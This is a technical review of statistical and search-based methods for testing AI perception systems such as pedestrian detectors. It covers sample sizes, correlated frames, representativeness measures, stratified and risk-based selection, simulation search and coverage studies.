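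Next, the engineer assigns probabilities to each property without considering the others. These are called marginal probabilities. For example, winter is a quarter of the year, a weather service can supply the share of foggy days, and a railway institute can supply the number of high-speed lines.

The engineer then describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Suppose 25% of days are cold and it snows on 5% of days. If the two were independent, 3.75% of all days would be both warm and snowy. Under the rule, snow falls only on cold days, so the marginal probabilities imply that 5% of days are cold with snow, 20% are cold without snow, and 75% are warm without snow.

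| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Warm | 0% | 75% | 75% |

Other dependencies are looser. Temperature tends to rise until midday and then fall, so the engineer draws a curve $F(t)$ of typical temperature against time of day. A program then looks for the joint probabilities $\pi(t,T)$ that keep both sets of marginal probabilities and lie as close as possible to the curve, by minimising

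$$\sum_{t,T}\pi(t,T)\,|T-F(t)| .$$

A noise setting spreads the probabilities more widely around the curve. Engineers could enter every conditional probability by hand, but Wiesbrock considers such tables impossible to maintain for a whole ODD. When someone adds a class or splits one in two, the program recalculates the joint probabilities.

The program turns the result into a Bayesian network, which draws each property in turn with probabilities that depend on the properties already drawn. A full set of draws gives an abstract test, such as a train on an urban line at a "fast" speed. A second step picks exact values, so "fast" (50 to 150 km/h) might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the scene.

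The engineer must also decide how finely to divide the properties. Wiesbrock proposes dividing them until the system is likely to fail equally often in all situations within a class. He concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. That claim is too strong for rare combinations. Statistics offices publish how often it rains and how often people walk along a road, but seldom how often people walk along a road in the rain after dark, so the probability of that combination depends mostly on an engineer's estimate.

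### How many images without a failure

With a way to draw images in the right proportions, the tester can work out when to stop. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, derive the simplest rule. If a detector fails on a share $p$ of images, it passes $n$ independent images without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, this probability must be at most 5%:

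$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 images with no failures to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 images. If one failure occurs, the same claim takes about 47,000 images, and with two it takes about 63,000. More generally, $n$ images without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

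The rule protects the customer but is hard on the developer. A detector that fails once in 20,000 images is twice as good as required, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 images without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both kinds of error. If $p_0$ is the highest acceptable rate and $p$ the rate the developer expects, then

$$n\ge\left(\frac{a\,\sigma+b\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2\qquad\text{with}\quad \sigma^2=p(1-p),\quad \sigma_0^2=p_0(1-p_0)$$

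where $a$ and $b$ are points on the normal curve. The tester sets $a$ by the chance of rejecting a good detector and $b$ by the chance of accepting a bad one, and a 5% chance gives 1.645. For rates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, with 5% for each error, this comes to about 315,000 images.

Checking a higher failure rate takes fewer tests. To check a claimed rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that a tester needs 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. This limit is lenient, because 513 failures is a rate of 5.5%, and a detector that fails that often would pass about half the time. To reject such a detector four times in five, the tester would have to lower the limit to about 494.

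The number of images needed becomes impractical if the claim concerns deaths. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that an average driver in Germany causes one death per 250 million kilometres or more. At one image every ten metres, that distance gives 25 billion images. They multiply this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because people will expect more of a machine, and by 2 because detection is allowed to cause only half the risk. The result is 1.5 trillion labelled images in their most favourable case, and they estimate that labelling would cost over a trillion euros.

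Using two detectors would reduce the amount of testing needed if their failures were independent. If each failed on one image in 100, both would fail together on one in 10,000, and a tester could check each detector's failure rate with a few hundred images. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers to be as different as possible, the two classifiers' errors still had a correlation close to 0.6. With that correlation, two networks that each fail on 1% of images would fail together on about 0.6%, 60 times as often as if their failures were independent.

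### Why video frames count for less

A camera that records 25 frames a second collects 30,000 frames in 20 minutes. These frames are far from independent, because a pedestrian whose coat blends into a hedge in one frame is likely to be just as hard to detect in the next. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, gives the example of an oncoming car whose reflective surface makes the system misjudge its position. The reflection persists, so the errors occur in consecutive frames.

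Gottschalk and colleagues suggest keeping one frame for every one to ten metres driven, a spacing they describe as an assumption. At 50 km/h, the 20-minute drive covers about 17 km, which leaves about 1,700 images at ten-metre spacing. Collecting 30,000 images at that spacing would take 300 km of driving. Even ten-metre spacing does not vary the weather, which may stay the same for the whole 300 km.

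A tester can estimate the loss from the correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring frames. For a simple series in which each value depends only on the one before, *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives the usual approximation:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.98, 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 300 independent ones. Images that share an origin also provide less information than independent images, even if they are not consecutive. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) used 176 drone sequences, eight from each of 22 flight programs. For one measured quantity, sequences from the same program had a correlation of 0.68, so the 176 sequences were equivalent to about 31 independent ones.

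Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what clustering does to a test without failures. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that one failure is followed directly by another. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is then

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda=p$, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the expression reduces to $(1-p)^n$. If nine failures in ten are followed by another, the number of images needed rises from 30,000 to about 300,000. Failures are just as frequent overall, but they come in runs averaging ten, and a tester can easily miss every run. Salako and Zhao studied software that acts on demand, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system, and warn that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic.

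### Measuring representativeness

Developers often have a dataset and want to know whether its proportions are right. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared ways to measure this as part of their work towards the European aviation regulator's requirements. Their networks use numbers such as distance and heading, not camera images, to advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, but the measures suit any condition whose target proportions are known.

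The traditional choice is the chi-squared test. The tester divides a parameter's range into bins and compares the share of the data in each bin, $Q_i$, with the target share, $P_i$:

$$\chi^2=n\sum_i\frac{(Q_i-P_i)^2}{P_i}$$

The tester rejects the dataset if $\chi^2$ is above the value that chance would exceed in only 5% of cases. Because $\chi^2$ contains the factor $n$, a large dataset can fail over a tiny deviation. Suppose half the images should show night and 50.1% do. With 1,000 images, $\chi^2$ is 0.004, far below the limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million, the number of rows in the aviation data, it is 7.9 and the dataset fails, although the proportions are the same. Stefani and colleagues saw this with the time left until two aircraft are closest. Their simulations had produced an almost perfectly even spread, but the test rejected it for every number of bins they tried.

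They therefore use two measures that do not grow with the size of the dataset:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}\qquad\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Cramér's $V$ measures the overall size of the mismatch, and is 0.002 in the night example for either number of images. The Kullback-Leibler divergence rises steeply when the data lack something that the target contains. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the group gives each empty bin a share of one in a million. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a fail, and the corresponding limits for $V$ are 0.1 and 0.4. These are the group's own guide values, not regulatory limits.

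| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | Divergence | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | even | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance | even | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Relative altitude | normal | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb rate | normal | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Bearing | even | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
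| Relative heading | even | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The data on altitude difference filled 90% of the bins, but most of the data points lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet in either direction. Stefani and colleagues had set the targets by expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude, so a dataset can fail because the target is wrong.

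They attribute the milder ratings under $V$ to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins. However, the published values of $V$ look too small for the formula. When two distributions nearly agree, the divergence should be close to $V^2/2$, but for distance it is about a hundred times larger. An extra division by the square root of the number of bins would explain this gap. If so, the correct values would be about ten times higher, and altitude, climb rate and bearing would fail on both measures.

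The method checks each parameter separately, so a driving dataset with the right share of night and the right share of rain would pass even if all the rain fell by day. Both measures are also insensitive to shortfalls in rare conditions. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pedestrians should include 100 wheelchair users (1%) but includes only one. The divergence is 0.036 and $V$ is 0.099, so the dataset rates as excellent on both.

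### Rare conditions and reweighting

Even a perfectly proportional sample contains few examples of rare conditions. If a child steps out from behind a van in one image in 10,000, a set of 30,000 images has about three such scenes, too few to tell whether the detector usually finds the child. *DeepSample* records a related complaint that, with an accurate network, testers spend most of their effort labelling images that it gets right.

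Testers also need enough images of each group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average just about meets the requirement, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. He concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately, so each group needs its own sample. By the $3/n$ rule, each sample would need 300 million images without a failure.

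Stratified sampling deals with part of the problem. The tester divides the ODD into strata, such as day and night, takes as many images from each as seem useful, and restores the true proportions in the calculation. If stratum $k$ makes up a share $W_k$ of real use, and $s_k$ of its $n_k$ test objects are missed, then

$$\hat p=\sum_k W_k\,\frac{s_k}{n_k}\qquad\text{with variance}\qquad \sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}$$

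where $p_k$ is the true miss rate in the stratum. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) derives the equivalent result for a classifier's accuracy.

The hypothetical detector from earlier misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night, and 5% of pedestrians appear at night. Suppose a tester can label at most 1,000 pedestrians. The table shows the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points. The last column is for the delivery van that encounters half its pedestrians at night.

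| Day / night | Overall (5.9%) | Night (80%) | Van (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 (proportional) | 0.52 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 869 / 131 | 0.48 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Testing equal numbers of day and night pedestrians makes the estimate of the overall miss rate slightly less precise, but cuts the standard error of the night miss rate to about a third. If the detector misses 400 of the 500 night pedestrians and 10 of the 500 day pedestrians, the raw miss rate is 41%, but weighting day and night by their shares in real use gives $0.95\times 2\%+0.05\times 80\%=5.9\%$. The same labels can be used for the van with different weights.

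The middle row gives the best split for estimating the overall rate. It uses Neyman allocation, which makes $n_k$ proportional to $W_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, so uncertain strata get more images. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this method, but their formula leaves out the square root. Without it, the split would be 699 to 301, and the overall estimate would be no more precise than one from a proportional sample.

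Reweighting requires accurate weights. If 7% of pedestrians appear at night rather than the assumed 5%, the true overall rate is 7.5%, and the 1.6-point error is larger than any sampling error in the table's first column. Reweighting also requires test results from every stratum. Wiesbrock proposes reweighting existing combinatorial test sets to match a profile, but Bosch's 21 tests leave nearly all of the 9,216 possible combinations untested, and weights cannot make up for missing results. The tester would have to merge combinations into a few broad strata and assume that the detector fails equally often throughout each.

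Instead of fixed strata, testers can give every image in a large pool its own chance of selection. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) uses this to pick images that the network probably gets wrong while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives one of the standard corrections. If image $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$, $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the pool has $N$ images, then

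$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A failure on an image that had a one-in-ten chance of being selected counts as ten failures in the estimate. If an image seemed safe and was given only a one-in-1,000 chance, a failure on it counts as 1,000. A poor guess about where the failures are therefore makes the estimate unstable.

Many methods use the network's own confidence to guess which inputs it will get wrong. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) found that stratifying by confidence became much less effective when the network was poorly suited to the data it received in use, which is the problem operational testing is meant to uncover. Confidence is also harder to use with a detector, because a pedestrian it has missed completely has no box and so no confidence score to sort by.

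## The case for testing where failures are expected

A proportional sample consists mostly of easy images. The detector in the day-and-night example misses 5.9% of pedestrians, so a tester who labels 50 pedestrians at random should find about three misses. Labelling 50 pedestrians at night would reveal about 40. Developers who want to improve a detector before release need failures to study, and may prefer the night-time set even though it greatly overstates the miss rate in use. They may also favour conditions in which a miss would do the most harm, such as a pedestrian directly in the car's path.

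Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test set as one whose problematic inputs uncover defects. The tester picks a measure of data quality, such as k-projection coverage, and adds images to fill the gaps it reveals. The new images were worth adding if the network does worse on them. The tester then repeats the process with another measure.

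One trial used a network that marks railway tracks in images. The test images contained 712 of the 714 listed pairs of labels, but the list did not include fog. Adding artificial fog to the images cut the network's score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) from 57.68% to 43.87%. Adding random noise cut it to below 5%, but a lower score doesn't always mean a better test set. Testers also have to consider whether an input is likely to occur in use.

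### Selecting risky images from a pool

The cheapest way to look for failures is to rank images that a developer already has. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a procedure called risk-informed slice coverage (RISC):

1. List conditions in which a miss is likely or dangerous. Hüger asked a language model for candidates and cut the list by hand to six slices.
2. Write a cheap rule for tagging each slice, such as low average brightness for night or a small predicted box for a distant pedestrian.
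3. Give each slice a weight.
4. Add up the weights for each image and select the images with the highest totals.
5. Report the results along with any slices that the selection hardly covers.

The weight $w_i$ of slice $i$ and the risk score $r(x)$ of image $x$ are

$$w_i\propto\frac{\text{severity}_i\times\text{exposure}_i\times\text{overreliance}_i}{\text{detectability}_i}\qquad\qquad r(x)=\sum_i w_i z_i(x)$$

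where $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. Exposure is how plausible the condition is in the operational design domain, and overreliance is the danger that good average results lead people to trust the detector too much. Testers can add a further term for uncertainty or poor image quality. The weights are expert judgements.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 frames from a car's front camera, with a budget of 200. The table shows each slice's weight and its share of the frames.

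| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 | Random 200 | Risk-selected 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to or overlapping a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The highest score was 0.46, for frames that combined a small pedestrian, a crowd and a pedestrian close to a vehicle.

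### Where the 98.5% comes from

Hüger ran a small detector, YOLOv8n, on the selected frames and compared its boxes with human labels. The main measure, critical failure discovery, is the share of selected frames that belong to at least one risk slice and contain at least one miss. As another comparison, Hüger used a third set of 200 frames chosen by simple hand-written rules.

| Selection | Critical failure discovery | Pedestrians missed |
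|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rules | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from the definition of the measure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of 0 and could not count towards the result, however many pedestrians the detector missed in them. A random set of 200 would contain about 73 of the other 366 frames, which limits its expected score to about 37%. The random set scored 34.0%, or 68 frames, which is roughly 93% of the eligible frames expected in it. In the risk-selected set, all 200 frames were eligible and 197 counted, so the rate among eligible frames rose from about 93% to 98.5%. Hüger's second measure rose from 7.56% to 27.81%. It also weights each failure by its risk score, so it favours a selection made by that score even more.

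The detector was also too weak for a demanding comparison. It missed about 95% of the pedestrians in the random set, so almost any frame with several pedestrians would contain a miss. Hüger shrank the images to 640 pixels, which probably made distant people very hard to detect. With a better detector, fewer frames would contain misses, and the trial would show whether the risk score can be used to find them.

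The share of pedestrians missed was lower in the risk-selected set. Hüger attributes this to the set having more frames in which the detector found at least one person. The tags for small pedestrians, crowds and nearby vehicles rely on the detector's own boxes. If the detector misses everyone in a clear daytime frame, that frame gets a score of 0 and the procedure does not select it, even though it is one of the worst failures in the pool. Taking the tags from a different detector would help, as long as the two detectors did not miss the same people.

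Ranking by total score can also exclude a condition. All 249 frames with small pedestrians scored at least 0.15, so a frame with only glare, at 0.11, could never enter the top 200. The risk-selected set contained none of the three glare frames, while the simple rules picked all three. Hüger gave glare a low weight partly because it was rare in the pool, but that rarity is a reason to include the few glare frames that exist. Hüger says the figures measure what the selection yields, not the detector's robustness, and recommends quotas for each slice and a random control set.

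A fairer measure is the share of all failures in the pool that a selection finds. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses it for image classifiers. Selecting 20% of the images by a risk score based on artificially corrupted copies found 67% of the failures under one set of mild conditions and 45% under another. Selecting the same number by the classifier's confidence found 58% and 36%, and a random selection would find about 20%. The risk score's gain over confidence was 9 percentage points in both cases, much smaller than the headline figure for RISC.

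### Search that moves towards failure

Selection can only find failures in images that a camera has recorded. In a simulator, a tester can create new scenes and use the result of each test to choose the next. The tester first defines which parameters may vary and runs a batch of random scenes. A program then scores how close each scene came to failure, keeps the closest, alters them slightly and runs them again.

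The program needs a graded score, because a pass or fail doesn't show whether a change helped. For a detector, the score could be its confidence in the box that best fits the pedestrian, measured before the threshold removes low-confidence boxes. For a whole driving system, testers usually use the distance to a collision.

An early study with pedestrians is Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*. It tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulated street where a pedestrian crosses from the right. The search varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the weather, the time of day and the colours of road users. It tried to minimise

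$$E=\text{distance to other road users}-\text{distance travelled}-1000\times\text{collisions}$$

where the first term adds up the distances over the whole run. With 200 simulations, this search found twice as many collisions as random testing. But many of the collisions did not recur when the group repeated the same test, because Apollo does not always behave in the same way.

Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about detection. The simulator sent Apollo the true positions of the objects around the car, so no learned detector had to find the pedestrian, and none of the collisions happened because a detector missed an object in a camera image.

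More recent searches start from near misses. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predict where the car could go next, pick out moments when it nearly failed, and vary the scene around them. Combining their method with an existing search tool increased the number of detected failures, again of whole driving systems, by up to 93.94%.

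### Covering arrays followed by local search

A search that makes small changes may never leave the area where it starts. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) therefore takes its starting points from a pairwise covering array. The simulated car relies on SqueezeDet, a learned detector, to find objects in rendered camera images, so a missed object can cause a crash.

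The scene is a one-way street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian. It has 16 factors, including the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's clothes, and fog. These allow 31 billion complete combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the 47 tests and calculate a robustness value for each. The value is positive if the car met the safety requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much.
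2. Take the test whose value is closest to zero. Keep its colours, car models and fog setting, and vary only the three continuous quantities: two car positions and the pedestrian's speed.
3. Choose each new test by simulated annealing, a search method that usually accepts improvements but sometimes accepts a worse result so as not to get stuck.
4. After at most 50 simulations, move on to the next most promising of the 47 tests. Stop when the total reaches 200.

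The tests aimed for a near miss or a very slow collision, because the simple controller made ordinary crashes easy to produce. Over 20 trials, the combined method came closest to this target on average. A covering array followed by random variation came second, and purely random testing came last. These results show that the combined method is good at finding borderline cases, which is a different task from finding as many missed detections as possible.

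Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, added a requirement for detection itself. If $W$ means that an object is visible to the sensor and $D$ that the sensor detects it, the requirement is

$$\Box\bigl((W\wedge\neg D)\Rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,t_1]}(D\vee\neg W)\bigr).$$

Whenever an object is visible but undetected, the sensor must detect it within $t_1$ seconds unless it goes out of view first. The group ran 195 tests from a covering array, then up to 300 search simulations for each requirement, starting from tests that the system had narrowly passed.

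| Requirement | Failures in the 195 tests | Further failures from search |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Timely detection of visible objects | 65 | 8 |
| No collision shortly after a sensor fault | 67 | 12 |

About one in three covering-array tests failed, compared with one in 25 to 60 search simulations. Failures were harder to find in the search because it started from cases the system had passed. But the search was not compared with 300 further random or combinatorial tests, so the result does not show that it was the best use of the extra simulations.

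The paper also gives an example of a detector error that depends on a combination of features. With a white car and a pedestrian in white trousers, SqueezeDet found the pedestrian but missed the car. With a different model of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. With a blue car and blue trousers, it found both. This is a single example, but it suggests that the reasoning behind combinatorial testing can apply to detectors as well as to hand-written code.

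Tuncali and colleagues warn that a search may produce crashes that no driver could avoid. If the search controls another car and every collision counts as a success, it can steer that car into the one under test. Testers have to limit what other road users may do, or count only collisions that the system could have prevented.

### Hunting for errors with generated images

Image generators let testers look for errors without building a simulated world. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) defines a systematic error as a set of attributes, such as the type, colour and position of each car, for which a detector consistently does badly even as the rest of the image varies. The paper's generator produced 1,200 street scenes. A version of YOLOv5 scored best on standard measures but did worse than two other detectors on the systematic errors found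 in scenes with two cars.

Such errors can be very specific. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), one detector mistook a purple coupé on a foggy morning for a suitcase. Other detectors did much better on the same combinations, and small changes in an object's position or size could remove an error. A tester would be unlikely to list "purple coupé in morning fog" as a test condition, which is a good argument for automated search. It is less clear how much such an error matters on the road.

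HyNeA, the program in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), uses the detector's output to steer the image generator. It creates a street image and adjusts the generator step by step until YOLOv8 makes an error. It succeeded in every street test, compared with 72% for an earlier method, and ran the detector about six times per test instead of 232. The difference in time was smaller, 113 seconds compared with 175, because each adjustment takes a lot of computation.

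However, if the generator erases a car, a detector that reports no car is right. People who checked HyNeA's images of animals and everyday objects judged that the original label still applied to about 79% of them. Weissl and colleagues did not repeat this check on the street images, so some of the 100% may not be real errors. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also reports unrealistic scenes and generators that don't reliably follow text descriptions of particular objects.

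*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts hazards into real driving images to see whether driving models react, and uses a standard detector to check the edited images. The detector found 99.3% of the visible hazards, so poor editing is unlikely to explain a model's failure to brake. Someone testing a detector would need a second detector for this check, and would risk discarding valid images that both detectors get wrong.

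### Many copies of one failure

A search that has found one failure tends to find more nearby. Two hundred missed pedestrians beside the same white van, each a few centimetres from the last, may all reflect one weakness. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, measured how well a search covers the whole failure region. They ran tests on an even grid to get a reference set $R$ of failing inputs, then calculated the average distance from each of these to the nearest failure in the set $S$ that the search had found:

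$$\text{CID}(S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\min_{s\in S} d(r,s)$$

A low value means that the search reached all parts of the region. A widely used genetic search did no better than random testing on an automated parking system and a network that reads handwritten digits. Rewarding the search for variety narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but the search still did not outperform random testing.

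Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to how such searches combine two scores, such as the distance to a pedestrian and the speed of the car. These searches look for tests that no other test beats on both scores. On a graph of the scores, those tests lie along a curve, so the searches leave most of the area filled by failures unexplored.

Ebadi and colleagues reported that their search produced more varied failures than random testing, but they measured variety by the average distance between failures. Two tight clusters far apart would score well on that measure even if most of the failure region were unexplored. Newer methods aim for variety directly. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, train a generator to produce many kinds of failure at a road junction. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language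 Model Applications* (2026) reports a search that found substantially more failures in language-model applications than random sampling did, with matching variety.

### When a search finds nothing

The $3/n$ rule for images without a failure doesn't apply to a search, because each step depends on the ones before it and the search may never have come near the failure region.

Reweighting doesn't solve this for risk-based selection either, because it requires every image to have had some chance of selection. In the RISC trial, the 800 frames outside the top 200 had none. A tester who also wants a failure rate has to label a separate random sample.

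Testers still need a rule for when to stop labelling. *AdaStop* (2026) compares the cost $c$ of labelling an image with the value $v$ of finding a failure, and stops when the share of recently labelled images that reveal a failure drops below $c/v$. If finding a failure is worth the cost of 50 labels, labelling stops once fewer than one in 50 of those images reveals a failure. On small image classifiers, this rule saved 70% to 91% of the labelling budget but missed 16% to 35% of the failures.

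*Part-X* (2021) identifies the lack of any guarantee as a major obstacle to using search for certification. Its algorithm estimates the probability that failures remain and the regions where they may lie. The demonstrations used standard mathematical test functions and a model of an F-16 fighter, whose inputs are far simpler to describe than a street scene.

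## Do test sets with higher coverage find more failures?

People who recommend coverage usually expect a test set with higher coverage to expose more of a detector's failures. Researchers check this by measuring coverage and failures on many test sets and seeing whether the two rise together. This check can easily mislead them, because a larger test set usually has higher coverage and also exposes more failures.

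If a detector fails on a random 10% of images, whatever they show, covering more conditions cannot help find its failures. The table shows what would happen if a tester drew random tests from Bosch's model of a child stepping into the road.

| Random tests | Pairs covered | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 91% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 99% | 5 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10 |

Coverage and failures rise together here only because both depend on the number of tests. A covering array of 21 tests has 100% coverage, but the tester would still expect 2.1 failures from it. A fair comparison therefore uses test sets of the same size. Size should mean the number of labelled objects, since a crowded crossing gives the detector more chances to miss someone than an empty road.

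Researchers also have to decide what to count, and the number of separate failure regions a set reveals is a better test of coverage than the number of misses. For the detector that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night, a set of 50 pedestrians, all at night, covers one of the two light conditions but should produce 40 misses. A set with 49 pedestrians by day and one at night covers both conditions but should produce about two. Counting misses would favour the set with lower coverage by a wide margin, although all 40 of its misses come from one failure region and it doesn't test the detector in daytime.

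### Results from ordinary software

Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes showed in 2014 how much the size of a test suite matters for ordinary programs. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and planted small faults in the code to see how many each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between code coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the number of faults caught no better than simple ones.

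Covering arrays may also have less of an advantage over random tests than expected. Suppose a program has a fault that one pair of values always triggers, and each of the 321 pairs in Bosch's model is equally likely to be that pair. A covering array of 21 tests always exposes the fault, while 21 random tests expose it 91% of the time.

The newest evidence on ordinary software is more favourable. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) scored 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and correlated each score with the faults the suites detected. They conclude that $t$-way coverage (their "value combination coverage") is a valid predictor of fault detection, but warn that a test suite's properties can substantially affect how well any such score works.

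Ordinary programs fail more consistently than networks do, so networks need their own experiments.

### Coverage and diversity in image classifiers

Most of the experiments on networks date from before 2025 and used image classifiers far smaller than today's detectors. Their numbers are out of date, but some of their designs are still worth copying. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) compared test sets of the same size. They used six pairings of a small classifier with a dataset, such as handwritten digits, clothes or house numbers. For each pairing, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether coverage correlated with faults among the 60 sets of each size. With seven coverage measures, this made 210 comparisons.

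To count faults, they gathered the images that a classifier got wrong and described each one by its features, a list of numbers from VGG-16, a network trained on a separate collection of photographs. They added the correct label and the classifier's incorrect label to each description, grouped similar images into clusters, and counted each cluster as one fault. Each classifier had between 85 and 187 faults.

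To check that the clusters were meaningful, the group retrained two classifiers on 85% of the images in each of the ten largest clusters, one cluster at a time. The retrained classifiers got about two thirds of that cluster's remaining images right but under a third of the images in other clusters, so the clusters are meaningful, though imperfect.

As an alternative to coverage, Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested geometric diversity, which ignores the classifier and looks only at the images. Let $V_S$ be a table with one row of VGG-16 features for each image in the set $S$. Then

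$$G(S)=\det\left(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\right),$$

which is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two similar images have rows that point in nearly the same direction, so they add little volume. (The formula gives zero if the set contains a duplicate or has more images than features.)

The table shows how many of the 30 comparisons for each measure found a statistically significant positive correlation with faults.

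| Measure | Positive correlations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Spread of the features (standard deviation) | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage (neurons that rank among the most active in their layer) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

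The seven coverage measures had 18 positive results out of 210. About five would be expected if coverage and faults were unrelated, so there may be a weak connection, but it was unstable. For one digit classifier, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation with faults of −0.28 in sets of 100 images and +0.27 in sets of 200, both statistically significant.

Diversity did better, but its correlations were typically around 0.3, which explains only about a tenth of the variation in how the sets rank. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the same VGG-16 features determine both how diverse a set is and which mistakes count as separate faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those the classifier got right. Sets that reached more of these clusters did not contain more faults, so the correlation with diversity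 is less likely to be an artefact. Describing the faults with a different network would have been a stronger check.

In preliminary tests that counted wrong answers instead of clusters, neither coverage nor diversity correlated significantly with the count. So this study gives testers no reason to use either measure to find as many failing images as possible. For finding different kinds of failure, it gives some support to diversity and very little to coverage.

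However, the design may hide an effect of coverage, because random sets of equal size from the same collection probably have similar coverage. The group did not deliberately build sets with high or low coverage, as a tester using a coverage criterion would.

### Retraining as a substitute for counting failures

Other researchers judge tests by how much a network improves when it is retrained on them. They reason that if tests with higher coverage reveal more of a network's weaknesses, retraining on those tests should fix more of them.

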